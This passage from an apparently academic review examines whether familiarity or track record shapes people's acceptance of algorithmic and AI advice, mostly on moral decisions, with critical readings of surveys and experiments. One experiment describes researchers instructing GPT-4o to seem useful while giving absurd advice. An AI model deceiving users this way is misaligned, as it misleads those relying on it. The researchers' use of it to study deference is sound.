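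Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, ran an experiment that comes close to a test of familiarity. They told 594 Americans about a college where either human admissions officers or an algorithm had reviewed applications for the past ten years. The college depended on this established method, which 85% of the field also used. Participants then read about a test in which reviewers had to pick out the 30 students who had gone on to fail from 100 old applications, and missed 16 of them. Some participants read that the established method had taken the test, and others that the alternative had. In a second experiment, 605 people read about a factory where a human analyst or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers.

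Finally, participants recommended either humans or algorithms for future use. Tariq and colleagues report how many chose whichever had made the errors. The figures below, calculated from their results, show the share who chose the algorithm.

| Established method | Who made the errors | Chose algorithm for admissions | Chose algorithm for loudspeakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 45% | 52% |
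| Human | Algorithm | 11% | 6% |
| Algorithm | Human | 82% | 93% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 19% | 31% |

When humans had made the errors, making the algorithm the established option raised the share of people choosing it from 45% to 82% for admissions and from 52% to 93% for loudspeakers. Tariq and colleagues argue that some of what researchers call algorithm aversion is a more general aversion to whichever option is the alternative. The algorithm was the alternative in most earlier experiments.

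But the errors mattered more than whether the algorithm was established. Averaged over the rows of the table, being established raised the algorithm's share by 23 percentage points for admissions and 33 for loudspeakers. Learning that the algorithm, rather than the human, had made the errors lowered it by 48 and 54 points, respectively. Fewer than a third of participants wanted to keep an established algorithm after reading about its mistakes. Tariq and colleagues suggest that being the established option might persuade people more than objective performance does, but their figures do not support this for visible failures. However, the comparison depends on how strong the researchers made each piece of information, and missing more than half of the failing students is a very poor result.

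Making the algorithm the established method also did little to soften judgments of its errors. Participants rated how serious and worrying the errors were on a scale from 1 to 6. For admissions, the algorithm's errors scored 5.01 when humans were the established method and 4.91 when the algorithm was. The gap between human and machine narrowed mainly because people judged human errors more harshly when humans were the alternative (4.60) than when they were the established method (4.23).

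Tariq and colleagues described the established method as in use for ten years, adopted by 85% of the field, and relied on by the college. The first two details are reasons to think that the method works, and the third is a reason to think that replacing it would be expensive. An unbiased person might keep it on those grounds, or because the untested alternative might be worse. Tariq and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities, and they did not preregister either study. Their results show that people accept an algorithm more readily when it is the normal way of doing things, but not whether people would do so if they knew that its long use was no evidence of quality.

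### Learning that other people use it

Information about other users can affect what people do as well as what they say. In Alexander, Blinder and Zak (2018), *Why trust an algorithm?*, participants solved timed mazes and could pay for help from an algorithm that they knew to be imperfect. Hearing that others had adopted the algorithm affected whether people bought it more than hearing how accurate it was. Similarly, in Judek's *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, people were more likely to use an algorithm to forecast stock prices if most of those before them had done so.

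Other people's choices are evidence of an algorithm's merit, and a newcomer may find them easier to interpret than an accuracy figure. A preference for adoption figures over accuracy figures therefore doesn't prove that familiarity outweighs merit. But if the earlier users were also copying others, a popular algorithm could keep gaining users without anyone having checked it.

Neither task involved a moral decision, and a poor algorithm would have hurt only the person who chose it. In kidney exchange, the person who decides to rely on the software is not the patient who may lose a transplant. Someone deciding for others might want stronger evidence than the fact that many hospitals have bought the system, or might find that fact an easy justification.

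### News about advances in AI

An experiment on news about AI also resembles a test of exposure. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,491 American adults in March and April 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT came out. Each person read three short news items, on language, medicine and dating. Half of the sample read items about AI, and the other half read items about other scientific advances.

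People trusted the AI advances less than other scientific advances in all three areas. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in dating. Nikolova and Angrisani describe this as the effect of learning about AI compared with learning about other science. We can't tell from this comparison whether learning about AI raises or lowers trust in AI, because every participant read some news and rated their trust only afterwards. Reading about AI could have raised trust in it and still left it below trust in other science.

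The pairs of items also differed in more than the presence of AI. In dating, one group read about chatbots such as Replika, which people use as romantic companions, and the other read about the roles of oxytocin and dopamine in romantic love. Distrusting a commercial product is different from distrusting a finding about the brain. The items were more alike in medicine, where the gap was smallest. One group read about an algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images, and the other read about an experimental mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer. To measure the effect of exposure, the researchers would have needed a group that rated the same AI systems without reading the news first.

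### Reading the advice itself

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) let participants read what a machine had written, whereas the experiments described so far only told participants about a machine. They took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions, and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write its own answers. They gave it one of Appiah's replies as an example so that its answers would be similar in style to his.

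In a pilot in autumn 2023, 187 people judged the advice without knowing who had written it. They included academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, business students, and members of the public. They rated the two sources similarly for usefulness. When people saw both answers side by side, they preferred GPT-4's in 57% of choices. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were so few of them that this could easily be due to chance.

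The researchers randomly divided the main experiment's 642 participants into three groups. Each person considered five dilemmas. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. Another group read the expert's and the AI's answers to each dilemma, with labels showing who had written each, and chose the more useful one. The last group did the same without labels.

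| What participants saw | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with sources | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Both answers, sources hidden | 46.3% | 53.7% |

The percentages are shares of choices, not of people. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, dates the studies to 2023 and 2025. It reports that participants who at first resisted the chatbot's advice accepted it more once they saw its quality. But the experiment did not track changes in anyone's opinion. Each participant belonged to only one group, so those who preferred a human before reading any advice never read it afterwards.

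Meincke and colleagues attribute the fall from 72.6% to 53.2% to people seeing how good the advice was, but they acknowledge that a change in the question's wording may explain some of the fall. People who saw only the dilemma said whose advice they would prefer to receive, while those who read the answers said which was more useful. Someone could find the AI's answer more useful and still want to hear from a person.

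Even with identical questions, the experiment could not have separated the effect of exposure from the effect of quality, because everyone who read the AI's advice read advice that readers judged good. Meincke and colleagues did not show anyone deliberately worsened advice.

Their results do hint that quality matters. In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had read the answers chose the AI less often than people who had not. These dilemmas, such as whether to move unattended beach gear, were less emotional than the rest. Appiah told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4 was more abstract. If only exposure mattered, its effect should not have reversed where the AI's answer was vaguer. But the researchers noticed this pattern only after the fact, and four dilemmas are too few to settle whether quality matters.

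The comparison between labelled and unlabelled answers is cleaner because people read the same texts and answered the same question. Showing the sources cut the AI's share from 53.7% to 46.8%. Readers who saw the labels also rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points higher than the AI's on a seven-point scale, while those who didn't rated the two about the same. So some people marked the AI's advice down because a machine had written it, even though they could read the advice itself. The drop in the AI's share, about 7 percentage points, was much smaller than the gap between choosing a human 72.6% of the time and an even split.

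These results all concern advice, which readers can ignore even if they find GPT-4's answer more useful. No one in the experiment had to let the AI decide anything. People who come to like an AI's moral advice may still want a human to make the decision, as nearly everyone did in Bigman and Gray's surgery study.

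## Surveys that compare familiarity with acceptance

Surveys can measure the familiarity people already have from using AI or hearing about it, whereas reading an article about kidney exchange makes a machine familiar for only a few minutes. They can also reach far more people than the hundred or so in each of Kramer's surveys. In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another of the same size in 2020, before chatbots were in common use. They asked people to rate their support, from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive), for self-driving cars, surgery by autonomous systems, automated defence against cyberattacks, and weapons that select targets and fire without human input.

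For 2020 they also built a familiarity index from 0 to 5. Respondents got one point each for using AI at home, using it at work, and letting a service such as Netflix choose films or music for them, plus one for each of two correct answers about machine learning. Most people scored low, with 648 getting 0 or 1 and only 46 getting 4 or 5.

People with higher familiarity scores were more supportive of every use except weapons. Horowitz and colleagues report that high familiarity, compared with low, went with 9% more support for self-driving cars, 10% more for surgery and 6% more for cyber defence. Those percentages match their regression results for a single point on the index, which are about 0.09, 0.10 and 0.06 on the four-point support scale. If the figures are per point, someone who scored 3 would be about 0.28 points more supportive of self-driving cars than a similar person who scored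 0. The gap between men and women was larger, at 0.42 points.

The index combines use and knowledge, so Horowitz and colleagues also tested its parts separately. The table shows how much support changed with each extra point on a measure or, for ride-sharing apps, with each step up in how often people used them before the pandemic. Asterisks mark statistically significant results at the 5% level.

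| Measure | Cars | Surgery | Cyber defence | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole familiarity index | +0.09* | +0.10* | +0.06* | −0.01 |
| Uses AI at home or work | +0.16* | +0.20* | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| Uses AI to choose films or music | +0.20* | +0.20* | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Correct answers about AI | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.04 | −0.14* |
| Ride-share use | +0.19* | +0.09* | +0.09 | +0.15* |

Use predicted support for cars and surgery, but correct answers to the knowledge questions did not. Horowitz and colleagues suspect that the questions were too hard. In one, respondents had to say which of four techniques was not an example of supervised learning (the answer is principal component analysis). A quarter of those who guess will get that right, which makes it harder to detect any real link between knowledge and support.

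For weapons, each correct answer to the knowledge questions was associated with 0.14 points less support, whereas people who used AI at home or work were, if anything, slightly more supportive. These tendencies largely cancel out in the index, so its flat result for weapons doesn't mean that familiarity was irrelevant. Horowitz and colleagues had expected weapons to be an exception because the public knows them from films and campaigns and almost never from experience. Weapons are also the only one of the four applications that obviously has to make moral decisions. People can judge a self-driving car or a surgical robot mostly on its reliability.

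Horowitz and colleagues also proposed that people who already hand a task to another person will find it easier to hand it to a machine. Self-driving cars had the support of 42% of the 564 respondents who had never used a ride-sharing app, compared with between 62% and 67% of those who had, depending on how often they rode. But frequent riders were also more supportive of autonomous weapons, by almost as much, and using a ride-sharing app seems unlikely to prepare anyone to let a machine choose targets. Ride-share users may be more open to new technology in general. They may also be richer, since these regressions adjust for age and education but not for income. The results for surgery did not support the proposal either. Nearly everyone already leaves operations to a surgeon, yet respondents were no more supportive of autonomous surgery than of self-driving cars.

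### Using AI and understanding it

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who know less about AI tend to be more willing to use it. They gave people multiple-choice tests of 17 or 25 questions about AI and compared their scores with their interest in using it. In the study that came closest to measuring delegation, 1,099 people said whether they would prefer a human or an algorithm to make the key decision in each of 26 tasks, such as hiring and firing employees or recommending a romantic partner. On a seven-point scale, preference for the algorithm fell by about 0.05 points with each extra correct answer, so people who got 22 of the 25 questions right were only about a third of a point less favourable to algorithms than people who got 15 right.

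The less knowledgeable participants' preference for AI doesn't seem to come from a belief that it was better. In another study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI rated it as less capable and were more afraid of what it might do to humanity. In a follow-up on the 26 tasks, people with lower scores also considered the use of AI less ethical. Tully and colleagues attribute their enthusiasm to awe, since people with lower scores were more likely to agree that AI "seems magical". If that is right, some people accept AI despite a low opinion of its merit. But Tully and colleagues measured knowledge without trying to change it, so they can't say whether teaching people about AI would make them less enthusiastic.

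The link also depended on the task. In their last study, some of the 1,006 participants considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, and others considered tasks from the same fields that do not, such as checking a news outlet's sources. People who knew less about AI were more willing to let it write the opinion piece and less willing to let it check the sources. Bigman and Gray's participants wanted moral decision-makers to have feelings, which suggests that moral decisions are closer to the opinion piece. If so, the people who understand AI least might be the most willing to let it make moral decisions, but this is a guess because the tasks came mostly from commercial and creative work.

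Across 27 countries, Tully and colleagues found that agreement with four favourable statements about AI was about six percentage points lower for each doubling of a country's AI skills score. The difference was nearer four points after they adjusted for each country's level of development. The opinion data date from late 2021, before ChatGPT. A country can also have many AI engineers and a public that knows little about AI. In addition, people could agree with one of the four statements, that AI would "profoundly change my daily life", while dreading the change.

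People who use AI more do not necessarily understand it better. When Tully and colleagues asked 401 people how often they had used five types of AI tool in the past six months, those who scored lower on a test of their understanding of AI reported more use. In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed the answers and found that this result came mainly from less common tools, such as image generators and meditation apps. The predicted chance of never having used such a tool was 50% for people two standard deviations below the average test score and 82% for people two above it. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the figures were 27% and 35%, and whether the link with test scores was statistically significant depended on what else the analysis adjusted for.

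Use and understanding can be related to acceptance in opposite ways because they teach people different things. Someone who regularly asks a chatbot for recipes learns that it is quick and that the recipes usually work, but not how it was trained or where it tends to go wrong. Someone who can define supervised learning may have a better idea of the chatbot's limits and never use it. Neither has learned how often a parole algorithm is wrong or whose interests it favors. So even the surveys that test knowledge don't show whether people accept a system because they know its record.

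Acceptance also varies with what people have learned about AI. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Why (Not) Use AI?*, asked 197 people about ten possible uses and found that those familiar with AI ethics were less accepting. In the Netherlands, Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026), in *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, analysed answers from 3,915 people about automated decisions in healthcare. Those more familiar with chatbots, deepfakes and other forms of AI expected greater automation to be more helpful and fairer, but also riskier. Each standard deviation of familiarity was associated with an increase of 0.18 standard deviations in expected helpfulness, compared with 0.08 for fairness and 0.07 for risk.

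Using answers from the first wave of a panel run by the research consortium AlgoSoc in March 2024, Westerbeek and colleagues found that people expected more helpful and fairer results if they trusted doctors to tell AI-generated content from human work. Their respondents may have been picturing a doctor who checks the machine, in which case they were not thinking about delegation. Two months after that survey, the University of Amsterdam (2024) reported that 70% of Dutch people did not use generative AI.

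### Attitudes as AI spread

AI has become much more familiar since then. In June and July 2026, only 21% of American adults said they had not used it in the past month, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If familiarity alone produced acceptance, acceptance should have risen over the past few years.

Surveys that cover the arrival of chatbots show the opposite. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares answers from January and February 2022 with answers from July and August 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT's release. The share of people who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans alone to make decisions rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly for four of the seven decisions the researchers described.

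The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to AI, has surveyed American adults five times since 2021, with between 1,099 and 1,344 respondents each time. Its *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that Americans were significantly more worried about AI in November 2026 than in late 2021. They had become more worried about harm to themselves, other Americans and future people. Enthusiasm was already rare before chatbots. Horowitz and colleagues cite a 2022 Pew Research Center report in which about 18% of Americans were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life.

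The Sentience Institute also asked Americans whether AI has feelings. The question is relevant because Bigman and Gray had linked resistance to machine decision-makers with the machines' apparent lack of a mind. More people attributed emotions to AI in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 the figure had fallen back to its 2021 level, even though AI use had grown over those five years.

These trends count against the idea that people come to accept AI as they get used to it. They don't rule out a smaller effect of exposure, because the public was also hearing about AI's failures and its threat to jobs, and bad news can cancel out the effect of repetition, as it did in Zajonc's experiment with photographs. The Sentience Institute surveyed different people each time, so its results can't show whether those who started using AI became more or less worried. The technology that people had in mind as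 "AI" also changed between 2021 and 2026.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on surveys by Pew, Ipsos and others, finds that majorities in most countries think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, but that nervousness about AI is increasing.

### Differences between countries

*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports some data that bear on Bigman and Gray's suggestion about Japan and its familiarity with robots. The data come from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries, surveyed through the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes around the world ask the same questions. Across those countries, an average of 57% would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, and about half would be uncomfortable having a robot operate on them. People in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable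 with both. Concern was highest in the Philippines.

The Japanese result fits Bigman and Gray's suggestion, but it could have many other causes, and neither question is about a moral decision. Differences between countries also account for only 5% to 7% of the variation in people's answers, so national differences in familiarity could explain at most that much, and probably less. Familiarity might still explain some of the disagreement within countries, where some people use AI every day and others never do. Fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, so people in some countries answered when chatbots were new and people in others when they were commonplace.

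### Why users are more positive

Polls often find that people who use AI trust it more. In autumn 2025, the public relations firm Edelman polled people in Brazil, China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Edelman executive who wrote up the results, an adviser on corporate technology, concluded that hands-on experience is the fastest way to build trust. In four of the five countries, employees who said AI had helped them find solutions at work were 26 to 46 percentage points more likely to trust it than those who said it had made no difference.

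The firm advises companies on their reputations, so it has an interest in finding that trust can be built, and the executive goes on to recommend training programmes and demonstrations. A bigger problem is that the survey compares people whom AI had helped with people whom it had not, and both groups may have used it equally often. If anything, the gap suggests that people trust AI when it works for them, which would be a response to merit, at least in the tasks they use it for.

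Users are also more positive about AI in surveys by researchers with less commercial interest. Annenberg, part of the University of Pennsylvania, found in summer 2026 that 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 9% of people who had not used it in the past month. But heavy users were no more hopeful about privacy or jobs. On privacy, 69% of heavy users and 68% of non-users expected a negative effect, and on jobs, 57% and 58% did. If use simply made people like AI, heavy users should have been more hopeful about privacy and jobs too.

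Annenberg's figures also can't show whether using AI made people optimistic or optimists were more likely to use it. Following the same people over time would help. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 respondents in both early spring and summer 2026, so it could check whether those who started using AI in between became more positive, but its published tables don't include that comparison. Even if new users did become more positive, using AI might not be the cause, since a new job might lead someone to use AI and also give them other reasons to like it.

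Age differences in the same survey show that familiarity is not the only influence on acceptance. Among Americans under 30, 37% had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, compared with 21% of those aged 65 and over. Yet 47% of the younger group expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30% of the older group. One reason may be fear for their jobs, as 69% of the younger group expected AI to harm employment. Someone who compared only age groups would therefore conclude that using AI makes people dislike it, the opposite of what they would conclude from comparing only heavy users with non-users.

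The wording of the question may also matter. Britain's Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 47% of people aged 16 to 29 agreed that AI would benefit them, compared with 36% of all adults. Young people may expect AI to benefit them personally and still fear its effect on their country.

### Acceptance of AI in general and of moral decisions by AI

Most of these surveys cover AI as a whole or a broad field such as healthcare. People can be comfortable with AI in everyday life and still distrust it where the stakes are higher. Of the 275 Australians surveyed for *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), 49% used AI outside healthcare at least once a day, but only 16% had high or very high trust in AI in healthcare. Horowitz and colleagues found a similar gap between support for a technology and willingness to use it. In 2020, average support for self-driving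 cars was 2.41 on the four-point scale, but average willingness to ride in one was 2.19.

People can also accept AI without believing that it has any moral ability. *Никакой морали* ("No Morality") (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2026) reports that the Russian polling organisation VCIOM found in July 2026 that only 6% of Russians thought AI could make decisions in line with ethical and moral norms. Yet 86% would allow its use, 19% everywhere and 67% in some areas of life. The first question measured a belief about merit, specifically about AI's values, but the poll didn't ask whether respondents would let AI decide anything.

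Mun and colleagues came closer to finding out what people object to by asking them to explain their answers. Each participant judged either five AI tools for personal health, such as one that gives medical advice, or five AI systems that would do a human's job. People said the health tools should be developed in about 84% of cases and the job-replacing systems in about 59%. For an AI primary-school teacher, the figure was only 38%.

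People who rejected a use of AI were more likely to give a reason based on rules, such as that it would be wrong in itself, than one based on costs and benefits. Some said that empathy is essential to being human and that AI lacks it. Fewer errors would not resolve that kind of objection, and years of seeing AI teachers at work might not either. But someone who objects because AI teachers would make mistakes could change their mind if the mistakes became rare. A survey that records only whether people accept a use does not distinguish these objections.

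Testing the link properly would require a large survey that asks people how familiar they are with a particular machine decision-maker, what they know of its record, and whether they would let it decide. Kramer's small surveys did not test what people knew. Horowitz and colleagues asked their national samples whether they would support using AI to decide who gets limited healthcare resources, which is very close to what kidney-exchange software does, but did not publish the answers.

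## Experiments that vary how good the AI is

Few surveys ask what people know about a machine's record. In an experiment, researchers can tell some participants that a machine has a good record and others that it has a bad one, then compare how they treat it. Meincke and colleagues did not do this with GPT-4's advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) report three experiments on moral advice, two of which varied the quality of the advice. They used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024, so their British participants had already had time to get used to chatbots.

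Landes and colleagues studied whether people follow a chatbot's moral advice, and why. People may be persuaded by an adviser's reasons, or they may adopt a judgment because the adviser gave it, which is moral deference. Most people defer to physicists about the states of matter, and this is uncontroversial. But many philosophers object to believing that eating meat is wrong only because a friend or a priest says so, partly because people who defer in this way never develop their own moral understanding. Moral deference can still depend on the adviser's merit if people defer to good advisers and ignore bad ones.

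### An AI that had just given absurd advice

The dilemmas were everyday ones, such as having agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finding that it would fetch $300 online. In the first experiment, 189 people read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. The advice always favoured the selfish option for some participants and the generous option for others. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but Landes and colleagues told half of the participants that it came from ChatGPT and the other half that it came from Frederick Shields, a philosopher with a PhD.

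Participants answered on a slider from −50 (selfish) to 50 (generous). Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher's advice as more reliable than ChatGPT's (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100), and when the advice was generous, they also rated him as more trustworthy. Yet Landes and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the two advisers influenced participants' answers. The estimated difference was about 2 points, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way, so one adviser could still have been much more persuasive than the other.

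The second experiment, with 490 people, is the better test because it varied what the AI had done. Participants first answered several dilemmas, including one about either the laptop or a used car. They then helped to test an experimental chatbot called AdviceAI by typing in two questions about problems people might face. AdviceAI was GPT-4o with instructions to be either very useful or useless while looking useful. When asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. AdviceAI next advised participants on one of the other dilemmas, and then they returned to the one about the laptop or the car. For that dilemma, both versions gave the same sensible advice, which GPT-4o had written for the first experiment.

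The shifts in the table are calculated from the regression that Landes and colleagues report. Ratings and answers both use scales from −50 to 50.

| | Useful AI | Absurd AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the AI's advice before the final advice | 38.0 | −33.4 |
| Rating of the AI's advice after the final advice | 30.5 | 0.6 |
| Shift towards generosity after generous advice | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Shift towards selfishness after selfish advice | 17.6 | 17.6 |

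People clearly noticed that the absurd AI was bad. They trusted it less and said they were less willing to follow its advice. But its final recommendation moved them at least as far as the useful AI's did. A large hidden effect is unlikely, since at the 95% confidence level the absurd record could have reduced the influence of the advice by about a fifth at most.

Participants may still have cared about merit despite this result. They may have judged the final advice on its reasons, which can be good even when the adviser is bad. They also knew that AdviceAI was experimental, so some may have attributed its earlier answers to glitches. The average rating of the absurd AI rose by 34 points after it gave a sensible answer, which suggests that people readily forgave it.

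### Good reasons, absurd reasons and none

Landes and colleagues therefore varied the AI's reasons in a third experiment. All 663 participants interacted with the useful AI, which finally recommended the selfish option. Some read the same reasons as before, others read a neutral restatement of the dilemma instead, and the rest read absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

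Landes and colleagues detected no difference in persuasion between giving people good reasons and giving them none. The average answer in these two groups combined fell from 25.3 to 16.9, a move towards selfishness. Absurd reasons backfired, moving people about 7 points towards generosity. The researchers had not predicted this result and advise caution about it.

Good reasons may still have helped a little. People who read the bare recommendation moved about 7 points, which implies that those who read good reasons moved about 10. Landes and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect a gap of roughly 9 points in the final answers, so they could easily have missed a gap of 3. The bare recommendation also included a reason, since it advised selling the laptop "for more money", which is the main argument for breaking the promise to the uncle.

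Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept moral advice when it "seems good enough". People check each answer for obvious faults and defer to it if they find none. Many people treat a chatbot's code or troubleshooting tips the same way, looking just closely enough to decide whether to try them.

Such a check is a crude response to quality. It catches absurdities such as sentient laptops, but nobody knows whether it would catch advice that is slightly biased or based on a plausible mistake, because the experiments tested only sensible and ridiculous advice.

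The stakes were also low, since the worst outcome was that a fictional uncle lost a cheap laptop, and participants never had to act on their answers. Landes and colleagues suggest that people may defer more in medical dilemmas, where the facts are complicated and the outcome is uncertain. Participants also didn't delegate any decisions, because they saw each recommendation before they answered and could always reject it.

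### The same result in a life-and-death dilemma

A larger experiment from May 2023 also found that reasons made little difference. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) analysed how 1,269 people from an American online panel answered a well-known dilemma. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Before answering, participants read advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument. The advice came from ChatGPT, but half the participants were told only that it came from a moral adviser.

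| Adviser named | Argument given | Would push, if advised to | Would push, if advised not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Neither including an argument nor changing the adviser's name made a significant difference, although participants noticed both. Those who followed ChatGPT's advice found it more plausible with an argument (4.31 on a scale from 0 to 6) than without one (3.49). They also gave ChatGPT less moral authority than followers of the moral adviser gave theirs.

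Krügel and colleagues think that people facing a painful choice take any advice that relieves them of it and then justify having done so. Their evidence is that people who followed advice from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible than did people who followed the same advice from the moral adviser. Perhaps those who followed ChatGPT could not appeal to its authority, so they credited its argument instead. *Justification optional*, the version published in 2026, says only that advice "might" offer such an escape. If the researchers are right, people's opinion of advice depends partly on whether they have already taken it.

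The advice also had a fault that participants could not see. ChatGPT had produced both recommendations, one for killing someone and one against, in December 2022, in reply to questions that differed only in wording. This inconsistency made it a poor adviser on the dilemma, but each participant read only one answer, so checking that answer for obvious faults could not reveal the problem. ChatGPT had stopped recommending either option by the time Krügel and colleagues wrote up the experiment.

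### An adviser modelled on criminals

In March 2021, well before ChatGPT, the same researchers had tried making an algorithm look untrustworthy from the start. In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) asked 1,593 Americans to imagine choosing between a friend and a stranger. The scenarios involved a recruiter who could hire a friend or a better-qualified stranger, a prosecutor deciding whose firm to raid, and a health official with one place to give out on a waiting list for donated kidneys. An adviser told each participant that favouring the friend was ethically acceptable or unacceptable.

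The researchers varied the description of the adviser. One algorithm imitated decisions based on the moral judgments of impartial human advisers, and another imitated decisions based on those of convicted criminals. For a third, the description said that nobody knew what its advice was based on. For comparison, some participants received the advice from an impartial human or a convicted criminal.

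| Adviser | Favoured the friend when told it was acceptable | Favoured the friend when told it was unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial human | 43% | 23% |
| Algorithm modelled on impartial humans | 34% | 20% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 32% | 21% |
| Algorithm modelled on criminals | 36% | 15% |
| Convicted criminal | 27% | 28% |

Participants ignored the criminal's advice, but the algorithm that imitated criminals influenced them about as much as the impartial human did. This is the opposite of algorithm aversion, because a bad background discredited the human but not the algorithm. It also suggests that Landes and colleagues' account needs a qualification, since people may reject advice from a human they distrust even if they would accept it from a machine as good enough. Landes and colleagues did not test a bad human adviser.

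The comparison with the human criminal is weaker than the others within each study because the researchers didn't assign people to the criminal or the algorithm at random. They collected the answers for the criminal after they had finished with the algorithm, and the later group contained many more men. The difference remained when they adjusted for sex and age. For the kidney waiting list, advice from the algorithm with an unknown basis seemed to have little effect, but only about 100 people answered that version, so this may be chance.

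Krügel and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed the algorithm was trustworthy because somebody had provided it to give ethical advice. Kramer's participants may have reasoned similarly when they heard that computers were already running kidney exchanges. Some people may also be unaware that an algorithm learns its judgments from its examples, or may think the pooled views of many criminals are sounder than one criminal's. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

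About three quarters of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, though more than half thought that most other participants would not have. Self-reports are therefore a poor way to measure whether an AI influences people.

### An experiment in which reasons helped

A smaller Russian experiment found that an AI was much more influential when it gave reasons. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted Solomon Asch's classic studies, in which people went along with a group that gave obviously wrong answers. They divided 165 people into four groups and gave them 18 dilemmas like the trolley problem. A control group answered without any influence. A second group answered on a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answer. The other two groups answered after hearing what they believed was an AI, but was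 actually a researcher playing recordings in a robotic voice. One of these groups heard only the AI's answer, while the other also heard a sentence or two of ethical justification.

The scripted answers went against what most people think is right on 12 of the 18 dilemmas. The researchers measured conformity as a distance, so lower scores mean more conformity. The average was 1.56 with the bare AI, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.12 with the actors. The last two averages did not differ significantly.

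People seem to have gone along with the humans and the AI for different reasons. On the video call, 56% of participants' spoken answers differed from those they wrote down privately, compared with 2.6% when the AI gave reasons. Disagreeing with six people is embarrassing, but participants apparently weren't embarrassed to disagree with a machine. In interviews, people who had heard only the AI's answers tended to call it undertrained or soulless, while those who had also heard its reasons credited it with knowing a lot about ethics. Both groups heard answers from the same script, which the researchers had chosen to be objectionable, so the reasons made people think better of the AI.

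This result is hard to weigh, partly because each group had only about 40 people. Venerina and colleagues also describe two ways of scoring conformity, by agreement with the scripted answers and by distance from "predicted" answers derived from the control group. They call the scripted answers deontological, meaning that the answers put duties ahead of consequences, yet some interviewees remember an AI that favored saving as many people as possible.

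If the result is sound, repetition might explain why it differs from the others. Participants heard the AI give one objectionable answer after another without reasons, which may have led them to see it as faulty. Krügel's participants read only one piece of advice about the trolley, so the AI could not build up a bad record. But AdviceAI had a bad record, and people followed it anyway. Perhaps a record matters only when it comes from the same kind of question, since dancing in the office has little to do with selling a laptop. Researchers could test this by showing participants a series of bad moral judgments from an AI before a good one.

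### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Outside morality, people do respond to an algorithm's record. The best-known evidence is from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's 2015 experiments on factual predictions. According to Krügel and colleagues, the main result was that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred a human's advice, even when they had also seen the algorithm do better than the human. Until they saw it fail, they tended to follow the algorithm more. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, cite a 2017 paper by Prahl and Van Swol as further evidence that people are less forgiving of an algorithm than of a human. Tariq and colleagues' participants also tended to reject an algorithm after reading about its errors.

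This is a response to quality, but it can lead people to the worse option. Suppose an algorithm errs in 10% of cases and a human in 20%. Someone who watches the algorithm make ten independent decisions has a 65% chance of seeing at least one mistake. If one mistake is enough to put them off, about two thirds of observers will abandon a system that errs half as often as its replacement. Their willingness falls when the algorithm errs, but it does not track reliability, because they have not compared how often each is wrong. Bigman and Gray's participants were given that comparison, and most chose the computer that made fewer bad decisions about surgery.

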